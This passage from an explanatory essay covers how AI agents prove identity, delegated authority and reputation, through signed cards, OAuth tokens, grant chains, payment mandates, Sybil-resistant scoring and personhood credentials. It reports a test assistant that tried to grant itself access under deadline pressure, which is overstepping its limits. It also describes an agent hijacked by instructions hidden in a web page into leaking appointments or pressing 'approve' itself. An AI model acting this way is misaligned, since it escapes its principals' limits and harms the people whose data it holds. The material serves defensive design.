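
Agent cards have a related problem. The signature in Ghumare's sample code has no expiry date, so if the clinic changes provider and publishes a new card, the signature on the old one stays valid. An attacker could still show the old card, with its old contact address, to anyone who would accept a copy that didn't come from the clinic. The clinic would have to retire the old signing key to stop this.

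Kroehl's stricter system gives every authorisation an expiry date and an address where a verifier can check whether the issuer has withdrawn it. If that address does not answer, the system refuses the request. In Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major instead forbid websites to discard a stored key just because the directory is unreachable, since one operator's outage would otherwise cut off all its agents at once. An attacker can block honest agents under Kroehl's rule by taking the revocation service offline. Under the Web Bot Auth rule, a stolen key may last longer if the thief can keep the directory offline. A clinic might reasonably accept a stored key for booking an appointment but require a fresh check before releasing records.

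### The model behind the key

A valid signature proves control of a key, and a key directory or signed card can tie that key to a domain. Neither shows which model wrote the message. The company at assistant.example could switch to a cheaper model, rewrite the instructions that every assistant follows, or connect a new tool, and its signatures would look the same. The key also stays the same when an outsider tampers with an agent, as the false "Chris" did.

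An agent's cryptographic key can stay the same after someone else gains control of the agent. This matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because a clinic that has had a hundred good exchanges with an agent will want to rely on that record. The record is tied to the key, so someone who buys the company that runs the agent, or who plants text in the agent's memory, benefits from it.

Hardware attestation can close part of this gap. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. As the program loads, the processor computes its hash. It can then issue a report that contains the hash, signed with a key built into the chip, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for that key. For an agent, the process could work like this:

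1. The agent's program creates its signing key inside the sealed area, where the operator cannot copy it.
2. The clinic sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the program's hash, the clinic's number and the agent's public key.
4. The clinic checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hash with those of programs it accepts.

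The clinic would then know that the key belongs to one particular program. If the operator had also loaded the model and its instructions into the sealed area, so that the hash covered them, any change to either would change the hash. This would meet the requirement in *Agent Trust Infrastructure* for a way to check which model and prompt are running.

The clinic would still need someone to examine the program behind the hash and re-examine it after each update. It would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's defences against tampering. Many agents send their text to a model on another company's computers, and a report on the agent's program does not cover that model. The most important limit for agents is that the hash describes only what the operator loaded at the start, so it would stay the same if the agent followed instructions in a stranger's message.

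Open agent networks have also made little use of attestation so far. Besides registries for identity and reputation, ERC-8004's designers planned a third to store independent checks of agents' work, including hardware attestations. Xiong and colleagues found that nobody had deployed this third registry on any of the three blockchains by mid-May 2026.

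## How can an agent prove whom it acts for and what it may do?

The clinic can tell from assistant.example's signature which company's software sent the request, but not which customer wants the records or what she has allowed her assistant to do.

### Lending the agent a password

The quickest way for the patient to give her assistant access is to share her password for the clinic's website. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the agency's identity specialists, describes this as common with both personal and work accounts.

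The clinic then sees the same login whether the patient, her assistant or a thief typed the password. Biometric Update's *Indicio* gives the example of Sarah, who lends her household assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares. One night it redeems 120,000 of her miles. The airline cannot tell whether her husband asked about a flight or somebody hijacked the account. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services, advises them to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a person took the action.

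The password also gives the assistant full access to the account, so a patient who only wants it to read her appointments has let it message her doctors and download her records as well. To end the assistant's access, she has to change the password everywhere she uses it.

Many services instead issue software an API key, a long secret string. This lets the service distinguish the assistant's traffic from the patient's, but NIST notes that a key works for anyone who obtains it and usually gives access to the whole service.

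### Tokens with limits

OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind most "allow this app to see your calendar" buttons, replaces the password with a token that carries limited permissions. According to *AIP* (2026), the Model Context Protocol has adopted a version of OAuth, and A2A supports one of its extensions. At the clinic it would work roughly like this:

1. The assistant sends the patient to the clinic's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, such as "read appointments".
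2. She logs in on the clinic's own page, so the assistant never sees her password, and approves or refuses the list.
3. The clinic's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, gives the assistant an access token. The token records her account, the assistant's identity, the permissions and an expiry time, and the server signs it.
4. The assistant attaches the token to each request.
5. The appointments system checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, and answers only if the request fits.

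She can now cancel the assistant's access without touching her password, and the clinic's log can show both names.

An ordinary access token, like Moltbook's tokens, works for whoever holds it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an add-on that NIST recommends as a defense against token theft, ties the token to the assistant's key pair, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

Permissions can also be too broad. Permission to "read records", for example, may cover twenty years of them. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows a token to be limited to one action on one item. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a similar case in which an employee asks a company assistant for access to a dashboard. She authorizes it only to submit one request to view that dashboard, and her approval expires if unused. The assistant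 never receives the power to grant access itself.

### Passing on part of a grant

Suppose the assistant hires another company's agent to arrange a ride to the clinic on Thursday. The ride agent needs only the time of one appointment.

With OAuth, the clinic's authorisation server can exchange the assistant's token for a new one issued to the ride agent. *HDP* (2026) explains that the standard for this exchange, RFC 8693, records who acts for whom in "act" entries, which can be nested. The clinic reads the new token from the outside in to see that the account is the patient's, that the ride agent is making the request, and that it is acting for the assistant.

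The clinic has to trust the server's account of that history, because the new token doesn't include the earlier signed tokens. The server also decides how much the new token allows. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that the ride agent could request and receive more permissions than the assistant had, because the standard doesn't require each grant to be narrower than the last. *AIP* adds that one organisation's server can't check another's tokens unless the two have arranged it beforehand.

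Several newer designs drop the exchange and let each holder write and sign the next grant itself. The receiver gets the whole chain. Combining the rules in *SentinelAgent* (2026) with the narrowing rule that most of these designs share, a chain is valid if:

- a human made the first grant,
- the recipient of each grant is the giver of the next,
- each grant contains a hash of the one before it,
- the permissions in each grant are a subset of those in the one before (*K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ),
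- every signature is valid, and no grant has expired or been withdrawn.

The hashes stop the ride agent from detaching its grant and attaching it to a broader one that the assistant holds from somebody else. In *AgentCap* (2026), the receiver works back from the newest grant to the first, checking at every step that the signature is valid, that the grant is no broader than the one it came from, and that it hasn't been withdrawn. It doesn't rely on the result of an earlier check. The assistant's software can't produce a well-formed grant that is broader than the one it received.

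*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification of every agent after it. If the clinic can't check the assistant that hired the ride agent, the ride agent's signature proves very little, even if that agent is honest.

There are also too many designs. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares several that record different things and need different software to read. One requires the receiver to run a small rules engine at every step, and another mainly documents that a human approved the task. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with a chain that a receiver could verify cryptographically, so the clinic could support one of these formats and still meet few agents that use it.

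### The patient signs a grant

According to Biometric Update, the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union have recommended that a grant of authority specify the principal, the person making the grant, the agent, the permitted acts and their limits, the period of validity, the grant's status, and whether the agent may pass the authority on.

The patient's grant could name her as both principal and grantor (for a child, a parent would be the grantor) and identify the assistant by its public key. She signs it on Monday, and it permits only reading her appointments at clinic.example until 5 p.m. on Friday. The assistant may pass the grant on once.

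On Wednesday the assistant asks the clinic for the patient's full records. The assistant's signature is valid and the grant is real, with two days left, but the clinic refuses because the grant does not permit reading records. As with the signature check, ordinary code should compare the request with the permitted acts before the booking agent's model sees the message. The clinic can state the missing permission in its refusal, and the assistant can then ask the patient for a second grant, perhaps "send the records to this specialist, once, by Thursday".

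| Request | Clinic's answer |
|---|---|
| The assistant asks for next week's appointments on Wednesday | Yes |
| The assistant asks for the full records on Wednesday | No, because the grant doesn't cover records |
| The assistant asks for appointments on Saturday | No, because the grant has expired |
| The ride agent, with a narrower grant from the assistant, asks for the time of Thursday's appointment | Yes |
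| The ride agent asks for all her appointments | No, because its own grant covers only Thursday |
| A thief with a copy of the grant asks for appointments | No, because the thief can't sign with the assistant's key |
| The assistant, following instructions hidden in a web page, asks for appointments and sends them to a stranger | Yes |

The clinic also has to know that the signature on the grant belongs to this patient. If she approved the grant after logging in on the clinic's page, it already knows this. A new patient has no account, so an outside service has to confirm her identity.

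### Identifying the person and the agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way to do this with identity providers that people already use, the services behind "sign in with" buttons. Their proposal has three linked tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from the identity provider and is the same as in an everyday login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and may describe its abilities and limitations.
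- The delegation token, which the user signs, contains hashes of the other two, the scope of the grant, and an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has withdrawn it.

A clinic that trusts the identity provider could check all three without having dealt with the assistant's company before. The hashes prevent anyone from pairing her delegation with a different agent. South and colleagues want the tokens to describe the agent's limitations because a service may otherwise overestimate what the agent can do. In their example, a telemedicine portal gives a text-only agent a patient's whole file, including a video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent diagnoses the patient without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat.

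The design reuses software that many companies already run, which seems to me its main practical advantage over the signed chains.

 It was also a proposal on paper, and it depends on clinics, assistants and patients settling on identity providers they all trust.

An identity for the company or the customer may still be too coarse when something goes wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session with one user. The ID would combine a unique string with facts such as who runs the system, its safety documentation and any earlier incidents. If a web page hijacked one of the company's million sessions, the clinic could block that session and keep serving the others. An agent that started helper agents would give them a link to its own ID, so an investigator could trace them back to it.

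Chan and colleagues considered three ways to cheat with agent IDs. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, which encrypted connections guard against, or forge one in another issuer's name, which signatures guard against. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, and to prevent this the issuer has to bind the ID to each message the agent sends. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and thought services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps at a slower rate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

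### Signed purchases

Delegation is most developed in payments, because the shop and the bank both want proof that the customer agreed. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), that proof is a mandate, a signed statement of what the customer has authorised.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy running shoes for at most $80 by Friday, and signs an open mandate containing those limits. The agent finds a pair for $72, and the shop produces a final checkout. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, the mandate then becomes closed, meaning it authorises one amount for one finalised checkout. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes the link between mandate and checkout as a hash of the transaction's contents plus a check on the signer's key. If the shop then raises the price to $79, the hash no longer matches, even though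 $79 is within the customer's limit. The protocol also returns receipts.

Two copies of a mandate that arrive at the same moment are harder to handle, since each may look unused. *Provable Authority* cites an extension to AP2 by Lan and colleagues that allows each mandate to take effect only once. The paper's own protocol also reserves part of the customer's total budget before each purchase. Otherwise an agent with $100 to spend could buy a $50 item at each of three shops that checked the budget at the same time.

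Early in 2026, *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described AP2 as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance that April, saying in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the protocol should not depend on one platform. Version 0.2, released at the same time, added support for purchases made while the customer is absent, according to the FIDO Alliance. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a FIDO working group will develop specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework.

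Trevor Butterworth, an executive at the identity company Indicio, argues that neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent independently establishes the customer's real-world identity. Indicio sells a product that would fill this gap. A shop can often accept the uncertainty because it gets paid either way, but a clinic needs to know who the patient is. Loosemore doubts for other reasons that the method will transfer easily from payments to health or benefits. A spending cap limits the damage from a bad purchase, and a bank can often reverse the payment, but the disclosure of a medical record can't be undone.

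### What NIST has asked for and produced

The draft that Booth and colleagues published in February asked, among other things, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to handle agents acting on somebody's behalf, and how to withdraw access. According to NIST's identity lead, Ryan Galluzzo, in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards, but more of them favoured extending existing ones. NIST has since decided to cover consumers' agents too, which brings its work closer to the clinic's problem.

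In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on October 27 by Harold Booth and three co-authors, sets out ten principles (summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter.

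NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The project page of NCCoE, the NIST centre doing the work, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and it takes feedback continuously. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term US agencies must now use for AI.) Laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with example builds are still to come, so for now NIST offers a clinic a checklist but nothing to install.

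### A hijacked agent with a valid grant

Better tokens don't prevent the attack in the last row of the clinic's table. Somebody plants instructions in a page the assistant reads, and the assistant uses a valid grant, within its limits, on behalf of the wrong person. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the consultancy KloudStax says that neither short-lived credentials nor hiding credentials from the agent prevents it.

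An agent can exceed its authority even without an attacker. The Biometric Update article about Emily describes a test assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried within seconds to grant the access itself.

A narrow grant limits the damage a hijacked assistant can do. Under the patient's grant, it can leak a few appointment times, which may be embarrassing, but not her records. Before acting on a more serious request, the clinic can ask her directly. The request for approval has to reach her by a route the assistant can't operate, such as a fingerprint check on her phone, because an assistant that controls her browser could press "approve" itself. The clinic should also write the text of the approval request, because if the hijacked assistant describes it, she may release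 her file thinking she is confirming an appointment.

Loosemore also recommends a receipt after each consequential action, so that the person can see and challenge what an agent did in their name. A receipt for a purchase may come early enough to get the money back, but if the agent shared records, it mostly helps the person find out who has them.

### Withdrawing a grant

If the patient withdraws her permission, the clinic can immediately cancel a token it issued itself. Cancelling a grant that somebody else issued, or that has passed through several companies, takes longer because each recipient has to learn of the change.

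Checking for withdrawn grants involves the same trade-off as checking for stolen keys, and a chain of grants makes it worse. *HDP* lets a receiver verify a chain offline, so the receiver can't find out that a grant was withdrawn an hour ago. *AgentCap* checks every step of the chain each time. If a chain depends on four companies' servers, each reachable 99% of the time and failing independently, all four are reachable only about 96% of the time.

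Short expiry times are the usual compromise. A token that lasts ten minutes remains usable for at most ten minutes after permission is withdrawn, but an agent that works around the clock needs 144 of them a day. To avoid asking the patient each time, the agent typically holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Thakker warns that a refresh token stored beside the agent is itself a long-lived secret, so a thief could again gain the lasting access that short expiry was meant to prevent. Withdrawing permission also doesn't recover data that the agent has already passed on.

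### Grants that people approve without reading

A careful grant helps only if the principal intends to approve everything in it. NIST compares the danger of unthinking approval to attacks in which thieves send someone login prompts until the person approves one. An agent that asks permission for every step trains its owner to give in the same way, even without an attack. Asking once for everything avoids the repeated prompts but produces a broad grant, which makes hijacking more harmful.

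South and colleagues suggest that people write their wishes in ordinary language, such as "let it work on project Alpha but keep it out of the financial folders". A model turns this into exact rules about which files the agent may open, and the person reviews them once. Conventional software then enforces the rules, so even a tricked agent can't open a folder they exclude. They chose rules about files and accounts over rules about tasks because "draft a report" is hard to define precisely, while a folder is either on the list or not. They left the question of how reliably a model translates wishes into rules to later work. A person who approves prompts without reading them may approve the rules the same way, though one review is easier to do properly than fifty.

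A service can reduce the burden by choosing good defaults. If the clinic offers "appointments for one week" as the standard grant and asks for a fingerprint only when records are involved, most patients will see one prompt, and a second one will be unusual enough to notice.

### Naming the principal without tracking her

An agent that identifies its principal in every transaction leaves a record of that person's activities. If Sarah's assistant presents the same key to an airline, a hotel and a pharmacy, the three can match their logs to trace her activity. A central service that checks every grant would see all of her dealings without needing anyone else's logs.

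Many services don't need her name. Selective disclosure lets her prove one fact and keep the rest private, and a common version works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a passport office, combines each fact about her (name, date of birth, nationality) with its own random number and hashes the result.
2. The issuer signs the list of hashes.
3. Her agent gives the hotel the signed list, plus the one fact the hotel needs and its random number.
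4. The hotel hashes those two together, finds the result on the list and checks the issuer's signature.

Without the random numbers, the hotel could hash each of the roughly 36,500 birth dates in a century until it found hers. Businesses could still use the signed list to identify her if she shows it twice, so she needs a newly signed list for each business or a more complex kind of signature. Indicio proposes connections that businesses can't link to one another.

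The clinic still learns who she is, because it has to know whose appointments to show. Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high. They note that whoever receives it can pass it on, so her privacy depends as much on the clinic's discretion as on the cryptography.

Unlinkable credentials protect privacy, but they also make it harder for recipients to tell when several agents act for the same person. With such credentials, Microsoft's three false auditors could have looked like the agents of three different people, unless an issuer had limited each person to one credential per service.

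## How can an agent judge a stranger whose identity checks out?

The patient's assistant needs to book her a ride to the clinic on Thursday, and a ride agent it has never used offers a good price. The agent's card is signed and its key matches its domain, but the assistant can't tell from this whether a car will turn up.

Guesses about how a stranger will behave are usually based on its reputation, a summary of its past behaviour. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two early studies of the auction site eBay in which negative comments lowered sellers' prices, at least for some products. This gave sellers a reason to behave well, but a seller with a bad record could register again with a new email address and leave the old comments behind. Reputation, like a blocklist, is more useful when it is harder to get a new name.

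### One party, many names

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked what a computer can learn about strangers on a network when no trusted authority vouches for them. Any number of them might be a single attacker using different names. Douceur argued that the computer can either test each name itself or rely on names it has already accepted to vouch for others, and that neither method works on a large network.

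A test has to demand something that one party could not do for many names at once, such as solving a hard puzzle for each within a time limit. But members' computers differ in power, so an attacker with 1,000 times the power of the weakest one can pass as 1,000 members. The tests must also all run at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and pass as any number of members.

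Letting members vouch for new names makes it easier for an attacker to get fake ones accepted. Suppose a new name needs ten members to vouch for it. An attacker with the computing power of eleven ordinary members can get ten fake names through the test, and those ten can then vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer gains if members run their tests at different times. In a network of 10,000 honest members, the attacker can show a different name to each group of ten, get all ten to vouch for it and end up with 1,000 accepted names.

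These limits apply at least as strongly to agent networks, since anyone can rent a thousand processors for an hour. Douceur concluded that a large network needs some authority to certify identities, and warned that designers often depend on one without noticing. One storage system of the time identified machines by their internet addresses, so its security depended on the body that allocates addresses, and an unrelated change to the addressing rules could undermine it. A clinic that counts how many different domains recommend a ride agent likewise depends on registrars to keep domains expensive.

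An authority solves the problem only if it gives each party exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure this.

### Why newcomers get a bad deal

Friedman and Resnick calculated how much a community loses when members can easily replace their names, even if everyone can see the full record of every name. In their model, members meet in random pairs each round, and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. In each round, a fraction α of the members leaves and newcomers replace them.

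If names are permanent, members can cheat anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and the threat keeps almost everyone cooperating. If names are free, a cheater can collect the payoff of 2 for cheating, take a new name and return as an apparent newcomer. If everyone stopped cooperating for a while after any cheating, the punishment would never end in a large community, because somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round.

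A more stable arrangement requires newcomers to cooperate even though established members sometimes cheat them, so a cheat who takes a new name loses more than it gains. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large community. If a fraction α of the members leaves each round, the average member gains at most about 1 − α/(2 − α) per round, compared with 1 under permanent names. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the members leave each round and about 14% if a quarter leave. Most of it falls on honest newcomers.

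Dues for newcomers were already common online. Some eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's check to clear before shipping, and people trading playing cards by mail expected the newcomer to send first. A clinic could similarly let unknown agents ask about opening hours but not patient records. Turnover is very high on networks where operators start an agent for one task and then delete it, so the model suggests that these networks would lose more than a stable community. They would also lack the truthful public record the model assumes.

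### Weighting opinions by trust

Adding up ratings fails once one party can create many raters. In 2003 Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed counting each member's opinion in proportion to how much others trust that member. They wanted to help people on file-sharing networks avoid members who handed out fake files. Their formula is

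t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

- **t** lists each member's share of all the trust in the network, so its entries add up to 1.
- **C** is a table whose rows show how each member divides its trust among the others. A member counts its good dealings with another minus the bad ones, treats negative results as zero, and scales the row to add up to 1.
- **Cᵀ** is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so that multiplying by it adds up what each member receives.
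- **p** divides one unit of trust among members whom the network's designers trusted in advance.
- **a** is the fraction of all trust that goes back to those members in each round.

A computer starts with t = p and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until t stops changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

In this example, agents A and B are honest, and S1 and S2 are fakes that belong to one attacker. A has had mostly good dealings with B, but S1 has also earned a little of A's trust.

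| Trust given by | to A | to B | to S1 | to S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, a = 0 and A and B each start with half the trust. In every round a tenth of A's trust goes to S1, and none comes back, because the fakes trust only each other. The fakes hold 10% of all trust after two rounds, 65% after twenty and over 99% after a hundred, and their share approaches 100%.

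Now set a = 0.2, with A and B trusted in advance. If F is the fakes' combined share, the shares settle where

A = 0.8 × B + 0.1
B = 0.8 × 0.9 × A + 0.1
F = 0.8 × (0.1 × A + F)

This gives A about 42.5%, B about 40.5% and the fakes about 17%. The last equation simplifies to F = 0.4 × A, so the fakes' total share does not depend on how many there are. If the attacker adds a thousand more that trust only one another, the total stays at about 17%. To increase it, the attacker has to gain more trust from A or B. If A gave S1 0.2 instead of 0.1, the fakes' share would rise to about 30%.

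An honest newcomer whom nobody has dealt with scores zero, below both fakes. Kamvar and colleagues accept that a stranger and a known cheat look the same in a row of the table, since both get zero. This removes the incentive to change names but puts newcomers at a disadvantage, much as dues do.

Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust does poorly against a particular attack in which two kinds of malicious member work together. One partner could keep earning an agent's trust by giving it perfect service, while the other cheats other agents using the trust that the first passes on to it.

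The result also depends on who chooses the members trusted in advance. Kamvar and colleagues suggest trusting very few, such as the network's designers, who have little reason to wreck it. They call the choice important but leave how to make it to later research. If the designers add S1 to A and B by mistake and trust all three equally, the fakes' share rises from 17% to about 45%.

On an open agent network, the operator of the main registry, a large payment company or a body such as a medical licensing board could choose the trusted parties that scoring starts from. Whichever one chose would then influence every member's score, including its competitors'. Alternatively, each agent could start from the parties it already trusts, and the same stranger would then have a different score for each agent.

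### Starting from one's own dealings

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tried this with payment records. They work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, and collected 66 million payments that agents made between March 23 and August 26 through x402, a protocol for paying within a web request. The payments went from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers and totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

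Suppose the patient's assistant has paid a pharmacy's agent $10. Another buyer has paid the same pharmacy $4 and the unknown ride agent $7. In the strictest version of the system, the ride agent's score with the assistant is $4, the smallest of the three payments that connect them. An attacker who owns the ride agent could create a fake buyer, have it pay the ride agent $1,000, and get the money back. But the fake buyer has no connection to the assistant until it also pays the pharmacy, and the attacker does not get that money back. A score of $4 therefore costs the attacker at least $4, and no number of fake buyers can raise the score above the $10 that the assistant spent.

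Many honest providers reach that ceiling, and the assistant cannot rank those that do, so Ramji and colleagues also tested looser versions. In a trial on 813 buyers, the provider that the best version ranked first was the one the buyer chose next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. To manipulate this version, simulated attackers had to spend about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that recommends whatever similar buyers use.

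The trial measured whether the system could predict a buyer's next choice, not whether the provider was honest. Someone the ride agent cheated once still appears in the records as a customer. The protection is also weaker when less money is involved. For a buyer that has spent $10, 20% is $2, which would not deter anyone who wanted a medical file. An assistant that has not yet made any payments has no history to judge a stranger by.

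*AgentValve* (2026) uses a similar network to decide how much an agent may pay a stranger. This addresses a weakness of global scores, which do not show how much money it is safe to risk on a party with 95 points. Attackers do not raise the amount that honest agents extend to their group by adding identities or having those identities extend large amounts of trust to each other.

### Agents that vouch for one another

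Before any of these systems, users of the email encryption program PGP were building a web of trust. They signed one another's keys, often after meeting in person, and a user could accept a stranger's key if enough trusted people had signed it. Douceur named PGP as the human model for vouching between computers. But once an attacker can create the identities that vouch, the signatures only look independent. Meeting in person, which agents cannot do, gave PGP some protection.

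Some agents have built a web of trust. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with accounts on public services, a budget to run on and no assigned tasks. One agent, liv, accepted a secret key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began to record a trust level for each contact. When one of them exposed a scam marketplace, it warned the others.

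They also wanted to tell an autonomous agent from a person who prompts a model and posts the output. An agent called sami proposed three kinds of evidence, which the others adopted: a credential for getting through an authentication gate without help, a continuous record of running on its own budget, and signatures from established agents that recognise the newcomer as a continuing peer. The agents sign hashes of each other's memory, so a peer can later check that the memory matches what was signed.

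Agents invented this scheme, but a stranger should give the signatures little weight, because one team runs all six agents and their signatures should count as one to an outsider. The budget records are also weaker evidence than they sound, since no agent earned enough to survive and the team began paying each an allowance of $15 a day. The scheme was also meant to show that an agent is autonomous and continuous, but an agent with both qualities can still cheat.

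Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, a proposed standard, would give agents a shared registry of endorsements and a way to trace chains of them. An agent could also file a denial, which would override other agents' endorsements in its own decisions only. An attacker who started a smear like the one in Microsoft's test would so have to persuade each agent separately. The registry would still need a rule about whose endorsements to start from.

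### What happened to ratings on ERC-8004

The largest test of open ratings so far is the reputation registry of ERC-8004. In *ERC-8004*, the first draft of the standard, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wanted to let strangers deal with one another across organisations, with stronger checks when more is at stake, as in a medical diagnosis compared with a pizza order. In that draft, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to leave feedback on it. The live version lets any account rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators, but an owner can get around this by opening another account.

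Xiong and colleagues, who counted the registrations, also collected every rating on the same three blockchains over the same period.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
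| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers by tracing each account's first funds and grouping accounts that led back to the same source. A shared source is only indirect evidence of common control, because unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same exchange. But accounts in the largest groups also went through long lists of agents giving the same scores with the same labels, as a script would. On Base, the researchers also checked whether reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 payments use. Only 6.2% had, so most reviewers there had probably never paid any agent through x402.

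A single rating can manipulate an agent's score, because the registry's own summary is a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, one more rating of (*n* + 1)τ − *nm* moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would take its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would still leave most scores easy to change, because most agents have so few ratings. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs only one more, of 100, to reach 90. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed only one rating of 100 to reach 90.

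On Base, that rating costs a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received about 70 cents in payments, or 259 times as much. These sums are tiny, but repeating the trick on thousands of agents would also cost little. The study did not examine whether anyone lost money because of a false rating.

Ratings often don't measure the same thing. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100 under the same label, and 730 ratings on Base were revenue figures. A blockchain preserves these ratings faithfully, but as *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* notes, it cannot determine whether information is true.

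Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, capping how much any one reviewer can contribute (one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times), and requiring each rating to cite a payment or a task. They would also count accounts that share a source of funds as one reviewer. I think the cap and the grouping are most useful together, because someone with a thousand accounts can easily get around a cap on each account. An attacker can get around both by funding accounts through separate routes, which costs more, and can get around the payment rule by paying itself.

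### One person, one name

Another approach is to tie each agent to a real person without revealing who it is. Friedman and Resnick described how in 2001, under the name of once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. They explained the cryptography with envelopes:

1. The patient writes a new public key on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
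2. An issuer checks that she has not asked before and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter.
3. She opens the envelope and uses the letter as proof that the key belongs to someone who has only one.

The issuer knows that she has a key but not which one. In the real version, called a blind signature, she multiplies the key by a random number before sending it and removes that number from the result. She can get a separate identifier for each community, so nobody can match her activity across them. She should wait a while before using a new identifier, or the issuer could guess from the timing that it is hers.

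People now usually call such a proof a personhood credential. The check in the second step is still the hard part. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people collect their identifiers in person. These come close to meeting Douceur's conditions for a fair test, because everyone has one body and nobody can attend two parties at the same time.

World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, checks people's irises instead, with a scanner called the Orb. It launched AgentKit on March 17, 2026, according to ForkLog (2026). The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes how a verified person can use the kit to delegate their World ID to agents, which can then prove that a unique human is behind them. PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* reports that the kit began as a limited beta for developers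 who hold a verified World ID. AgentKit works with x402, and Particle News reports that a website can ask for the proof alongside a payment or instead of one.

The website can recognise when many agents belong to one person and limit them as a group, for instance to one free trial. Commonly, the person's software computes a code from a secret and the website's name. All of that person's agents produce the same code at the clinic and a different one at the pharmacy, so the two cannot use the codes to link their records. The victims of Microsoft's three fake auditors would have seen the same code from all three.

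This would suit hobbyists who run agents at home better than most schemes, because it does not require a domain, a company or a track record. It also removes the reason for charging newcomers dues, since a person who cheats cannot start again under a new identity.

One serious objection to iris scans is that people cannot replace their irises after a leak as they would a password. World's answer is zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove they are verified without revealing anything else. These proofs hide people's identities from websites, but people still have to trust the scanner and its operator. Websites also have to trust the issuer, because an issuer that cannot link credentials to people could sign a million extra ones for itself, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

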